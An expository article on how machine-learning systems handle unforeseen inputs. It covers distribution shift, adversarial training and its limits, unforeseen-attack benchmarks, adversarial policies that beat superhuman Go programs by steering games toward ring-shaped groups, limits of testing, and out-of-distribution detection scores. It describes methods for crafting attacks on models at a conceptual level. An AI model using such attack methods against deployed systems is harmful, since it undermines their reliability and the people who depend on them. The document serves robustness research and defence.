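# Robustness to unforeseen inputs, and whether it requires machine cognition

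## What counts as an unforeseen input, and what would machine cognition add?

Robustness to unforeseen inputs is a machine-learning system's ability to behave acceptably on kinds of input that neither its training data nor its designers' tests covered. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and no set of examples contains everything the system will later meet. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate the problem with a classifier (a program that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list) trained only on images of cats and dogs. If it is shown a photograph of an airplane, it will still return "cat" or "dog", since it has no third answer. It may even do so with high confidence, because training made it sensitive to features that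 separate cats from dogs, and an airplane can have some of those features by accident.

Suppose an animal shelter uses this classifier to sort photographs uploaded by the public into two albums, one of cats and one of dogs. The airplane photograph would go into one of them, and people looking for a pet would see it. That mistake does little harm, but a car or a medical scanner can fail in the same way.

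Researchers disagree about what a machine needs to cope with such cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Hector Levesque have argued that handling outliers, inputs very different from those a system usually receives, requires something like general understanding. Much safety engineering relies instead on alarms, safety margins and simple fallback behaviour. Evidence cannot settle the disagreement while "unforeseen", "cope", "cognition" and "requires" each have several meanings.

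### How the world can differ from the training data

Statisticians describe a stock of examples by its distribution, that is, by how probable each combination of input and correct answer is. Write x for the input (the pixels of a photograph) and y for the correct label. The training distribution is then P_train(x, y), and a distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution that the system meets in use:

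P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

This is a very weak condition. If half of the training photographs show dogs and six in ten later uploads do, the distribution has shifted, even though each photograph looks familiar on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish a failure. Whether the system fails depends largely on which features changed and whether its behaviour relies on them.

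Calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, requires a stronger criterion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They define a second distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region of possible input-label pairs holds more than that share of the second distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the training distribution's. Photographs of airplanes are OOD relative to photographs of cats and dogs because a region can contain practically all the airplanes and no cats or dogs. The summer surplus of dogs is not OOD because no such region exists for it.

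The joint probability is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often an input occurs and P(y | x) describes which label is right for that input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The categories are the same but look different, as with a dog at night, a blurred dog or a cartoon of a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists mundane causes such as a camera that starts to blur, more rain than the maximum the designers assumed, and an owner who imports an American car into Britain.

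In semantic shift, an input belongs to a category missing from the list of labels, as the airplane does. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) usefully treat semantic and covariate shift as two separate axes, since an input can move along either or both. Their formula for semantic shift fits less well because it holds P(x) fixed and changes only P(y | x), whereas airplanes among the uploads also change the mix of images. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in the inputs.

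Researchers divide semantic shift further into near and far OOD. For the shelter's classifier a fox is near and an airplane is far. The line between them is less firm than the words suggest:

- For a small benchmark with ten categories of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues sort by content. Photographs of other objects are near, while handwritten digits and patches of texture are far.
- For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, they found that meaning gave no clear ruling, and they call "far" whatever existing detectors find easier. That far cases are easier to detect is then true by construction.
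- *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining detectors, reserves "near" for a new category alone and "far" for a new category together with a marked change of appearance. By that rule a cartoon of a fox is far, however close foxes are to dogs.

Covariate shift comes in degrees too. For a classifier trained on daylight photographs, a dog at dusk is a near case and a cartoon dog is a far one. Researchers differ on whether to call such cases OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still label it "dog". Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, use the term more broadly to include covariate shift, because an engineer wants to know when a car whose vision system was trained on daytime images is driving at night.

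Another kind of change is concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change (P(y | x) changes while P(x) does not). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model from before 2023 that is asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question is ordinary, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag it.

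Systems that act can encounter something new in more ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the label "OOD" does not specify which part of the situation changed. The change may be in the starting position, the sensors, the reward, or the way the world responds to an action, as when a car's tyres lose grip. An acting system can even cause its own shift by steering into situations that its training never reached.

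### Rare and new

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) distinguishes novelty from rarity on roads, since a novel addition to the driving environment need not be rare. Electric scooters were new when they first appeared on city streets, but they soon became common. A snowstorm is rare in Madrid, but every car maker knows about snow, can collect pictures of it and can decide in advance what the car should do.

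Rarity also depends on how much driving one counts. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will meet it about once a century, while a fleet that covers a million miles a day will meet it daily. This is why engineers use the term "edge case" for an unusual situation that the system was not designed or trained to handle. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* collects definitions which add that such a situation needs specific design attention, and which define "rare" relative to a full-scale fleet. Some writers distinguish edge cases, where one condition reaches an extreme, from corner cases, where several ordinary conditions combine badly, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that many papers use the terms as synonyms.

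Edge cases matter because they are common taken together, even though each kind is rare. These many rare kinds of situation are called the long tail. If 10,000 kinds of situation each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every hundred miles on average. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives examples involving stop signs, even though they are standardized. A car must recognize a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs. But it should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, one that hangs on an open gate, or one printed on someone's shirt.

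A rare input can still come from the training distribution. A hairless cat among thousands of furry ones is an outlier, but Li and colleagues warn that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution and need not indicate a shift. Hodge and colleagues add another boundary, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the makers claim that a system is safe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain for a car built for the European market. The makers' safety claim does cover a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though the model may never have learned it.

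Whether an input is unforeseen depends on what people expected as well as on the data. Designers may foresee night driving but fail to collect night-time images, so a night-time image would be OOD for the model but surprise no one. At the opposite extreme is the black swan, a rare event of great consequence that people did not expect. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) attributes such events partly to human misjudgement, in which people treat an event as impossible when its probability is only small. Collecting more of the data that designers think relevant does little to prepare a model for such an event, because they would not think to look for it.

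### Three things that "coping" can mean

The problem entered the AI safety literature as "robustness to distributional change", one of five research problems about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). In the paper's example, a cleaning robot moves from a factory to an office and uses harsh chemicals that suited the factory floor, or meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues asked for a model that often performs well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly". They treated what to do next as a further question. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues separated withstanding hazards, which they called robustness, from identifying them, which they called monitoring.

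So there are three achievements here, and a system can have any of them without the others.

The system may still give the right output. A classifier that labels a dog correctly at dusk has done everything the shelter wants, whether or not any part of it detected the poor light. It can't label the airplane correctly, because none of its available labels is right.

The system may detect that the input is unfamiliar. This is very useful for the airplane but can be a nuisance for the dog at dusk, since a shelter that gets an alarm for every dim photograph will soon switch the alarm off. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between robustness to a change in appearance and the ability to detect it.

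Or the system may respond sensibly. It could abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else, for example by putting the airplane in a tray for a volunteer to look at. Detecting that an input is new does not guarantee a sensible response, because even a correct warning is useless if it arrives half a second before a collision. A sensible response does not always require detection either. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path will brake for one that its makers never imagined, without any signal that the object is new.

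An argument that a machine could never have *recognised* some strange object therefore leaves open whether it could have stopped in front of it.

### What "cognition" and "requires" can mean

"Cognition" covers a range of capacities, which run roughly as follows from the least demanding to the most.

- *A familiarity score.* The system computes a number for how unlike the training data an input is, and raises a flag when the number crosses a threshold. Methods for computing the number differ widely. Nobody calls this cognition, and it serves as the baseline: if a score and a prepared response suffice, the stronger capacities are not necessary.
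- *A world model*, an internal representation from which a system can predict what its actions will lead to. Hodge and colleagues describe planners in autonomous vehicles that use one to compare possible futures. With a world model, the shelter's system could predict that filing the odd photograph under "dog" brings complaints and that setting it aside costs a volunteer ten seconds. It could do this without identifying the airplane.
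- *Reasoning from general knowledge.* The system uses facts from outside its task: airplanes are machines, the shelter houses animals, so neither album can be right. Yang, Han and colleagues describe detectors that borrow knowledge of this sort from a language model.
- *Metacognition*, a system's monitoring of its own knowledge and performance, and its use of that to change what it does. Amodei and colleagues point to the human version, the skill of recognising "our own ignorance" in an unfamiliar situation. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs that they can handle.
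- *General intelligence*, the ability to learn and to solve problems across roughly the range that people manage, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. A generally intelligent sorter might guess that the sender had attached a holiday picture by mistake, and write back to ask for the dog.

These capacities are ordered by how demanding they are, but a more demanding one does not always include the others. A chess program has a perfect model of its small world and no general knowledge. The border between a familiarity score and metacognition is also contestable. The score describes the input, while metacognition concerns the system's own reliability, and a classifier may be reliable on strange-looking dogs but unreliable on ordinary-looking ones. Still, a system that halts when the score marks an input as unfamiliar is using the score as a proxy for its own competence. If that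 counts as metacognition, the claim that robustness requires cognition becomes much easier to defend but loses most of its interest.

"Requires" can mean necessary for *perfect* handling, where the system does the right thing with every possible input, or for *acceptable* handling, where failures are rare and mild enough for the purpose. Safety engineers work with acceptable handling, which is a stricter standard for a car than for a photo album. Hodge and colleagues write of a system that is "acceptably safe", and note that the way of deciding this varies with the field and the applicable standard.

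The two readings call for different evidence. If a car without general intelligence meets an agreed standard over enough miles and in enough kinds of places, it refutes the claim that acceptable driving under those conditions requires general intelligence. It cannot refute the claim that perfect handling requires general intelligence, because it will have made some mistakes. But if no system can handle every input, a generally intelligent machine cannot either, so the car's mistakes are no reason to think it needed cognition.

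## Why can a model not be made resistant to every kind of failure?

A model can learn to withstand many kinds of bad input, but its designers have to specify those kinds first. Much of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. For the shelter's classifier, an adversarial example might be a photograph of a cat that looks unaltered to a person but that the classifier labels "dog". The research matters even for systems that few people would bother to attack, such as the shelter's, because attackers search for the inputs on which a model does worst, and ordinary testing may never come across them.

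### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model practises on altered inputs. It repeats three steps.

1. The designers choose a threat model, the set of changes that the defence should withstand. A digital image is a list of colour values from 0 to 255, and the designers might let every value move up or down by at most 8. Researchers call this an L∞ limit. An L2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few values may change a lot if the others hardly move.
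2. For each training image, a search procedure looks within the permitted set for the version that the model handles worst. It measures this by the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets more wrong.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that the loss on this worst version falls. The correct label stays the same, since a slightly altered cat is still a cat.

The worst version changes as the model changes, so the search has to run again at every round. As a formula, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal extend in a paper discussed below, adversarial training looks for the model f that achieves

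min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label, S(xᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of that image, and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search, and the outer minimum represents the training. Training this way often lowers accuracy on unaltered images and, as Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, increases differences in accuracy between categories.

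The formula does not constrain the model's answer for any image outside S(xᵢ). A larger set would cover more images, but it can't include every image, because someone could then replace the cat with a dog, and the model would have to answer both "cat" and "dog" to the same picture. The set should contain only images with the same right answer. The largest such set for a photograph of a cat is the set of all pictures of cats, and anyone who could write that set down exactly would already have a perfect cat classifier. So in practice designers use sets that are easy to describe mathematically, and these leave out most of the ways a picture of a cat can vary.

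### What happens outside the threat model

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it almost unprotected against another. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a classifier against L2 changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. It classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, and 70% of images under the L2 attack. Under an attack that slightly warps the image, moving pixels instead of recolouring them, its accuracy fell to 2%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

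*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* turned this kind of check into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The first version came out in August 2019 with four new attacks, which imitated fog, snow, JPEG compression artefacts and patterned noise. It also introduced a metric called UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness (OpenAI, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, 2019). UAR compares a defended model's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy of models trained against that attack, so a score near 100 means the defence does about as well as one built for that attack.

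In an early version of the benchmark, training against L2 changes raised the average UAR from about 14 to about 51. Training against L2 and L∞ changes together took twice the computing power and added almost nothing. When a model trained only against L∞ changes, stronger training attacks helped at first, but beyond a certain strength its average score on the other attacks fell while it kept improving against L∞ attacks. Researchers who tested only with L∞ attacks, as most did, would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

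*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents a later, much larger version with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. One overlays wood rings on the image, another scatters coloured polygons, and another adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes. Each attack searches for the settings that do the most damage, so the snow attack is far harsher than random snow. The team also ran a human study to check that the altered images kept their meaning. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over eight of the attacks, and defenders may not train on any of the test attacks.

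| Model | Unaltered images | L∞ attack (limit 4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

ResNet-50 is an older image classifier, and the ConvNeXt models are newer. Of the two defended ResNets, the one that does better on the familiar L∞ attack does worse on the unforeseen ones. The model in the last row has no resistance to L∞ attacks, yet it outperforms both defended ResNets on the unforeseen ones, apparently because of a better design and broader training. The best model in the comparison, DINOv2, also learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images, and it scored about 27%. Broad training therefore helps against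 unforeseen attacks, but they still succeed most of the time even against DINOv2.

An average can also hide large differences between attacks. The defended ConvNeXt classifies 48% of images correctly under the wood attack but 2.5% under the polygon attack. An opponent who knew this would use polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a real case in which advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

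The benchmark's eight attacks are unforeseen only because the rules forbid defenders from training on them. Once the benchmark is public, anyone can prepare for them. Nobody can draw a random sample of attacks that no one has thought of, so a good UA2 score is direct evidence about the eight attacks that one research team selected and only indirect evidence about attacks invented later.

### Guarding against several kinds at once

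Designers could instead train a model against every known attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained some models to minimise the average loss over all the attacks and others to minimise the loss under the worst attack for each image. No model trained against several attacks matched the models trained against only one.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model of the data. Suppose one feature of the input strongly indicates the correct label and thousands of others each indicate it weakly. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can cancel the combined effect of the weak features but can hardly affect the strong one, so a model robust to this attacker should rely on the strong feature. A second attacker, limited only in the total amount of change, can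 use all of it to reverse the strong feature, so a model robust to this attacker should rely on the weak ones. A model that resists one attacker is therefore vulnerable to the other. The proof covers only data with this structure, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs in experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defended models under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average accuracy across the attacks had improved over the years, but accuracy on the worst attack was still too low to be useful. Dai, Xiang and colleagues report in *Position* (2024) that the best model had 3.30% accuracy on this measure. Average accuracy is informative if attacks arrive at random, as bad weather does, but worst-case accuracy matters more when an opponent can choose the attack.

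Some of the difficulty remains even when every attack is known in advance. In 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues used Tramèr and Boneh's worst-attack method to train a CIFAR-10 classifier against four known attacks from the start. After 61 hours of training, it classified only 37% of images correctly when each image was altered by whichever of the four attacks was most effective against it.

### When robustness carries over to a stronger attacker

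An attack is usually called "unforeseen" if nobody used it in training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a stricter definition. Under that definition, an attacker is unforeseen if their real threat model is a strict superset of the one used in training, which means that for practically every input they can make all the changes the designers expected and some others. Image warping fits the definition if the attacker can choose between warping and the expected changes.

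Write L_S(f) for the model's expected loss under the worst changes in S, and L_T(f) for the same under T. L_T can't be smaller than L_S, because the attacker has more options. The question is how much larger it is. The answer of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal depends on what they call variation. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a category from them. The variation V(h, T) of the feature-producing part h is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same image, averaged over images. They prove a bound:

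L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constants ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the final choice of category respond to a change in the features. If the permitted changes move the features only slightly, they can do little harm.

Designers who don't know T can't measure V(h, T), but they can measure the variation under S. To use that measurement, they need an "expansion function", which gives an upper bound on the variation under T for a given variation under S and shrinks to zero when the variation under S does. Such a function exists for one simple class of models, in which the features are a linear function of the pixels and no direction of change affects them more than some fixed number of times as strongly as any other. For these models, small variation under one L_p limit (the family that includes L2 and L∞) guarantees fairly small variation under another.

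In other cases there is no such rule. Suppose the designers trained only on unaltered images, so that S(x) contains only x. The variation under S is then zero for every model, even one whose features change wildly when an image is slightly altered, so it can't predict how robust a model will be to T. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that the existence of an expansion function is unproven for real neural networks and that their bound can be loose. In the networks they measured, however, variation under one L_p limit rose roughly in step with variation under another.

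The theory suggests adding λ times the variation under S to the training loss, which penalises models whose features move a lot. λ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ changes got 2.5% of images right when the attacker could choose among the original attack and several unforeseen ones, and the penalty raised this to 12.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 73%, which is a large loss for a system that will rarely face an attacker.

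### The Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether enough skill would remove these weaknesses. Its rules are fixed and complete, and its programs, which learned by playing millions of games against themselves, play far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In a later version of the paper, the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat it. It steered the game towards positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged badly. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, and a strong human player learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

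KataGo's developers then knew what kind of failure to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. The second alternated, for many rounds, between training a new attacker and retraining the defender against it. The third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped attack, so the defenders had failed to generalise even within a known kind of failure.

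The Go results show that a program's average play can be excellent even though it has a serious weakness that millions of games had not revealed. They don't show that a very capable system will fail often in ordinary use, because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that had stopped learning, and keep whatever worked. Ordinary hazards for a car, such as rain and electric scooters, aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

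### Why testing cannot list every failure

Testing faces a related limit even without an opponent. Suppose the shelter's volunteers have set aside 2,000 odd uploads and sorted them into kinds, such as airplanes, screenshots and drawings. (All the shelter's numbers here are invented.) They have found 400 kinds, and 240 of these have turned up exactly once. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next odd upload will be of a kind not yet on the list:

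chance of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen once) / (number of cases seen) = 240 / 2,000 = 12%

If we remove any one of the 2,000 uploads, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind occurred only once. This is true of 240 uploads, or 12%, each of which would have been the first of its kind even if it had arrived last.

If the volunteers collect 2,000 more odd uploads and 320 kinds have then appeared only once, the estimate drops to 320 / 4,000, or 8%. Doubling the number of uploads has cut the estimated risk of surprise by only a third. This slow decline is typical of a long tail, where every new batch of cases includes more kinds that occur only once.

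The estimate doesn't show what the missing kinds look like or how much harm they could do. It also depends on how finely the volunteers sort, since someone who files every breed of sheep separately will find more kinds that occur once. And it assumes that uploads keep coming from the same source. If a new phone app starts adding cartoon ears to people's pets, the earlier uploads are of little use for predicting the next one.

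Another rule covers the case in which testers have seen no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence can rule out any p that would make that record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 uploads have all gone into the right album, the true error rate could still be as high as one in a thousand.

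The rule requires enormous amounts of testing for rare disasters. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. At the time, test fleets had covered only a tiny part of that distance.

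If the car's software changes, the earlier miles may no longer count. The trials must also resemble later use, because miles on dry motorways are little evidence of how the car will drive in icy villages. An attacker deliberately breaks this condition by choosing inputs that the testers would almost never have sampled.

### Recovering from a new attack

If nobody can prevent every failure, designers can at least prepare to repair one quickly. In their 2024 position paper Dai and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for resilience as well as robustness. They picture a defender who has already put a model into use when someone discovers a new kind of attack. A resilient defence then has to meet four conditions:

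- It still withstands the older attacks, with an error of at most δ_k.
- It offers some resistance to the new attack from the start, with a larger tolerated error δ_u.
- Within a short time Δt, an update brings the error on the new attack down to δ_k as well.
- Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

The problem has two versions. In the easier one, called continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how the new attack works and can generate examples of it to train on. In the harder one, the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive during use.

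Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the easier version. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L2 changes, then introduced image warping, L∞ changes and recolouring one at a time, and briefly trained the model further after each one.

When the model trained only on the newest attack, it lost much of what it had learned before. Its accuracy under warping was 54.5% after the round devoted to warping, but fell to 11% after the L∞ round and to 4% after the recolouring round. The researchers therefore mixed old attacks into each new round and added a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's output scores. This penalty is closely related to the 2022 penalty on variation.

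With the penalty in place from the beginning, the model got 48% of warped images right before it had trained on any, compared with 2% without the penalty. Each later update took about three hours. At the end, the model got 35% of images right when each was altered by the worst of the four attacks. Training on all four attacks from the start reached 37%, but took 61 hours in total, compared with 27 for the model updated in stages. On two other image collections, training on all four from the start did better by a larger margin.

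A repair that takes three hours instead of a complete retraining is valuable to anyone whose model is already in use. But this defender faced new attacks one at a time, each with a description exact enough to generate unlimited practice examples. The shelter gets no such description with its first airplane. Even after all the repairs, the worst of four known attacks still succeeded on about two images in three.

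## How does a machine tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Nobody can repair a model after a new kind of input appears unless something detects that input first. The usual tool is an OOD detector, which compares a score for each input with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues write the rule as

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ

where S(x) is a score for how unfamiliar x is and λ is the threshold. Many detectors compute a familiarity score instead and flag the inputs that score too low. Most of the research concerns the choice of score.

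### Scores from the classifier's output

Suppose the animal shelter adds a third album, for rabbits. For each photograph the classifier first computes three numbers called logits, one per category, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for that category. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

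The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It works with any trained classifier and requires no extra computation. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that later methods do not easily beat.

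Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information which softmax discards. It adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm:

log-sum-exp = log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The energy, a term from physics, is the negative of the log-sum-exp. A familiar input should have a high log-sum-exp and therefore low energy.

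A classifier might give a clear photograph of a cat the logits (9, 2, 1). The exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 8,113. The largest probability is 8,103 / 8,113, or 0.999, and the logarithm of the sum, called the log-sum-exp, is 9.0. If it gives an airplane the logits (3, 2.5, 2), the exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 7.4, which add up to 39.7. The largest probability is 0.51 and the log-sum-exp is 3.7.

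| Photograph | Logits | Largest probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 9.0 |
| Airplane | (3, 2.5, 2) | 0.51 | 3.7 |
| Teapot | (4, −3, −4) | 0.999 | 4.0 |

A threshold of 0.9 on the largest probability lets the cat through and flags the airplane, and so does a threshold of 6 on the log-sum-exp. The teapot's logits are the cat's with 5 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the teapot gets the same probabilities as the cat and passes the first threshold. Its log-sum-exp is 5 lower than the cat's, so only the energy score flags it.

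Liu and colleagues found a real case like this. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The log-sum-exp separated the two images more clearly, at 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to raise the logit of the correct category, which dominates the sum for familiar inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Some categories may also have high logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each category's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy, which it then combines with other signals.

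### How well a score separates new from familiar

Designers usually have many familiar inputs and few novel ones, so they often set the threshold to accept a fixed share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. To compare scoring methods without picking a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one.

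If three ordinary photographs have unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones have 3 and 5, there are six pairs of one ordinary and one novel photograph. The novel photograph scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector systematically ranks novel inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones.

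AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so it can be good even if the underlying probabilities are badly wrong. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly got even higher probabilities. The AUROC was 0.95 when a CIFAR-10 classifier was given photographs of scenes. It was lower for subtler differences, falling to 0.75 when a program that sorted messages by topic was given topics left out of its training, and to 0.61 when a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was given blogs.

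A system in use needs a specific threshold, so a second common measure evaluates the detector at one. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, then report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. Some papers instead report the share of novel inputs the detector misses when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones pass. Both measures are abbreviated FPR95, though they can differ a lot for the same detector.

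Liu and colleagues use the reversed version. At that threshold, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, the largest-probability score missed 51% of the images and the energy score missed 33%. The improvement across all thresholds was much smaller. The average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A million inputs then include 100 novel ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 familiar inputs, or about 50,000. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are novel, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

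share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

Here only about 0.2% of alarms are real, or one in 527. If a volunteer needs ten seconds to check each alarm, finding the 95 novel inputs takes 139 hours. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from one in 20 to about one in 10,500.

If one input in ten is novel, the same detector works well. Among a million inputs, it raises 95,000 true alarms and 45,000 false ones, so about two alarms in three are real. Its AUROC is the same in both cases because AUROC doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this and also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

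### Distances between features

Other detectors use the network's features instead of its output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features are from the average features of each category. Write h(x) for the features of input x and μ_c for the average over training images in category c. The unfamiliarity score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

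S(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within categories and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot.

Suppose there are two features, which vary independently. Within each category, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A photograph that differs from the cat average by 10 in the first feature scores 10²/10² = 1, and one that differs by 5 in the second scores 5²/1² = 25. The second photograph is more unusual, because cats often vary by 10 in the first feature but almost never by 5 in the second. Ordinary distance would rank the first photograph as more unusual.

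Lee and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The largest-probability score detected 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. The Mahalanobis rate rose to 96% when they also altered each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest category and combined distances from several layers of the network.

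These additions have settings that someone must choose. Zhang and colleagues list this paper among several in which researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of images as the final test, which can make results look better than they would be on truly unforeseen inputs. Lee and colleagues report that their method also does well when tuned on familiar data alone.

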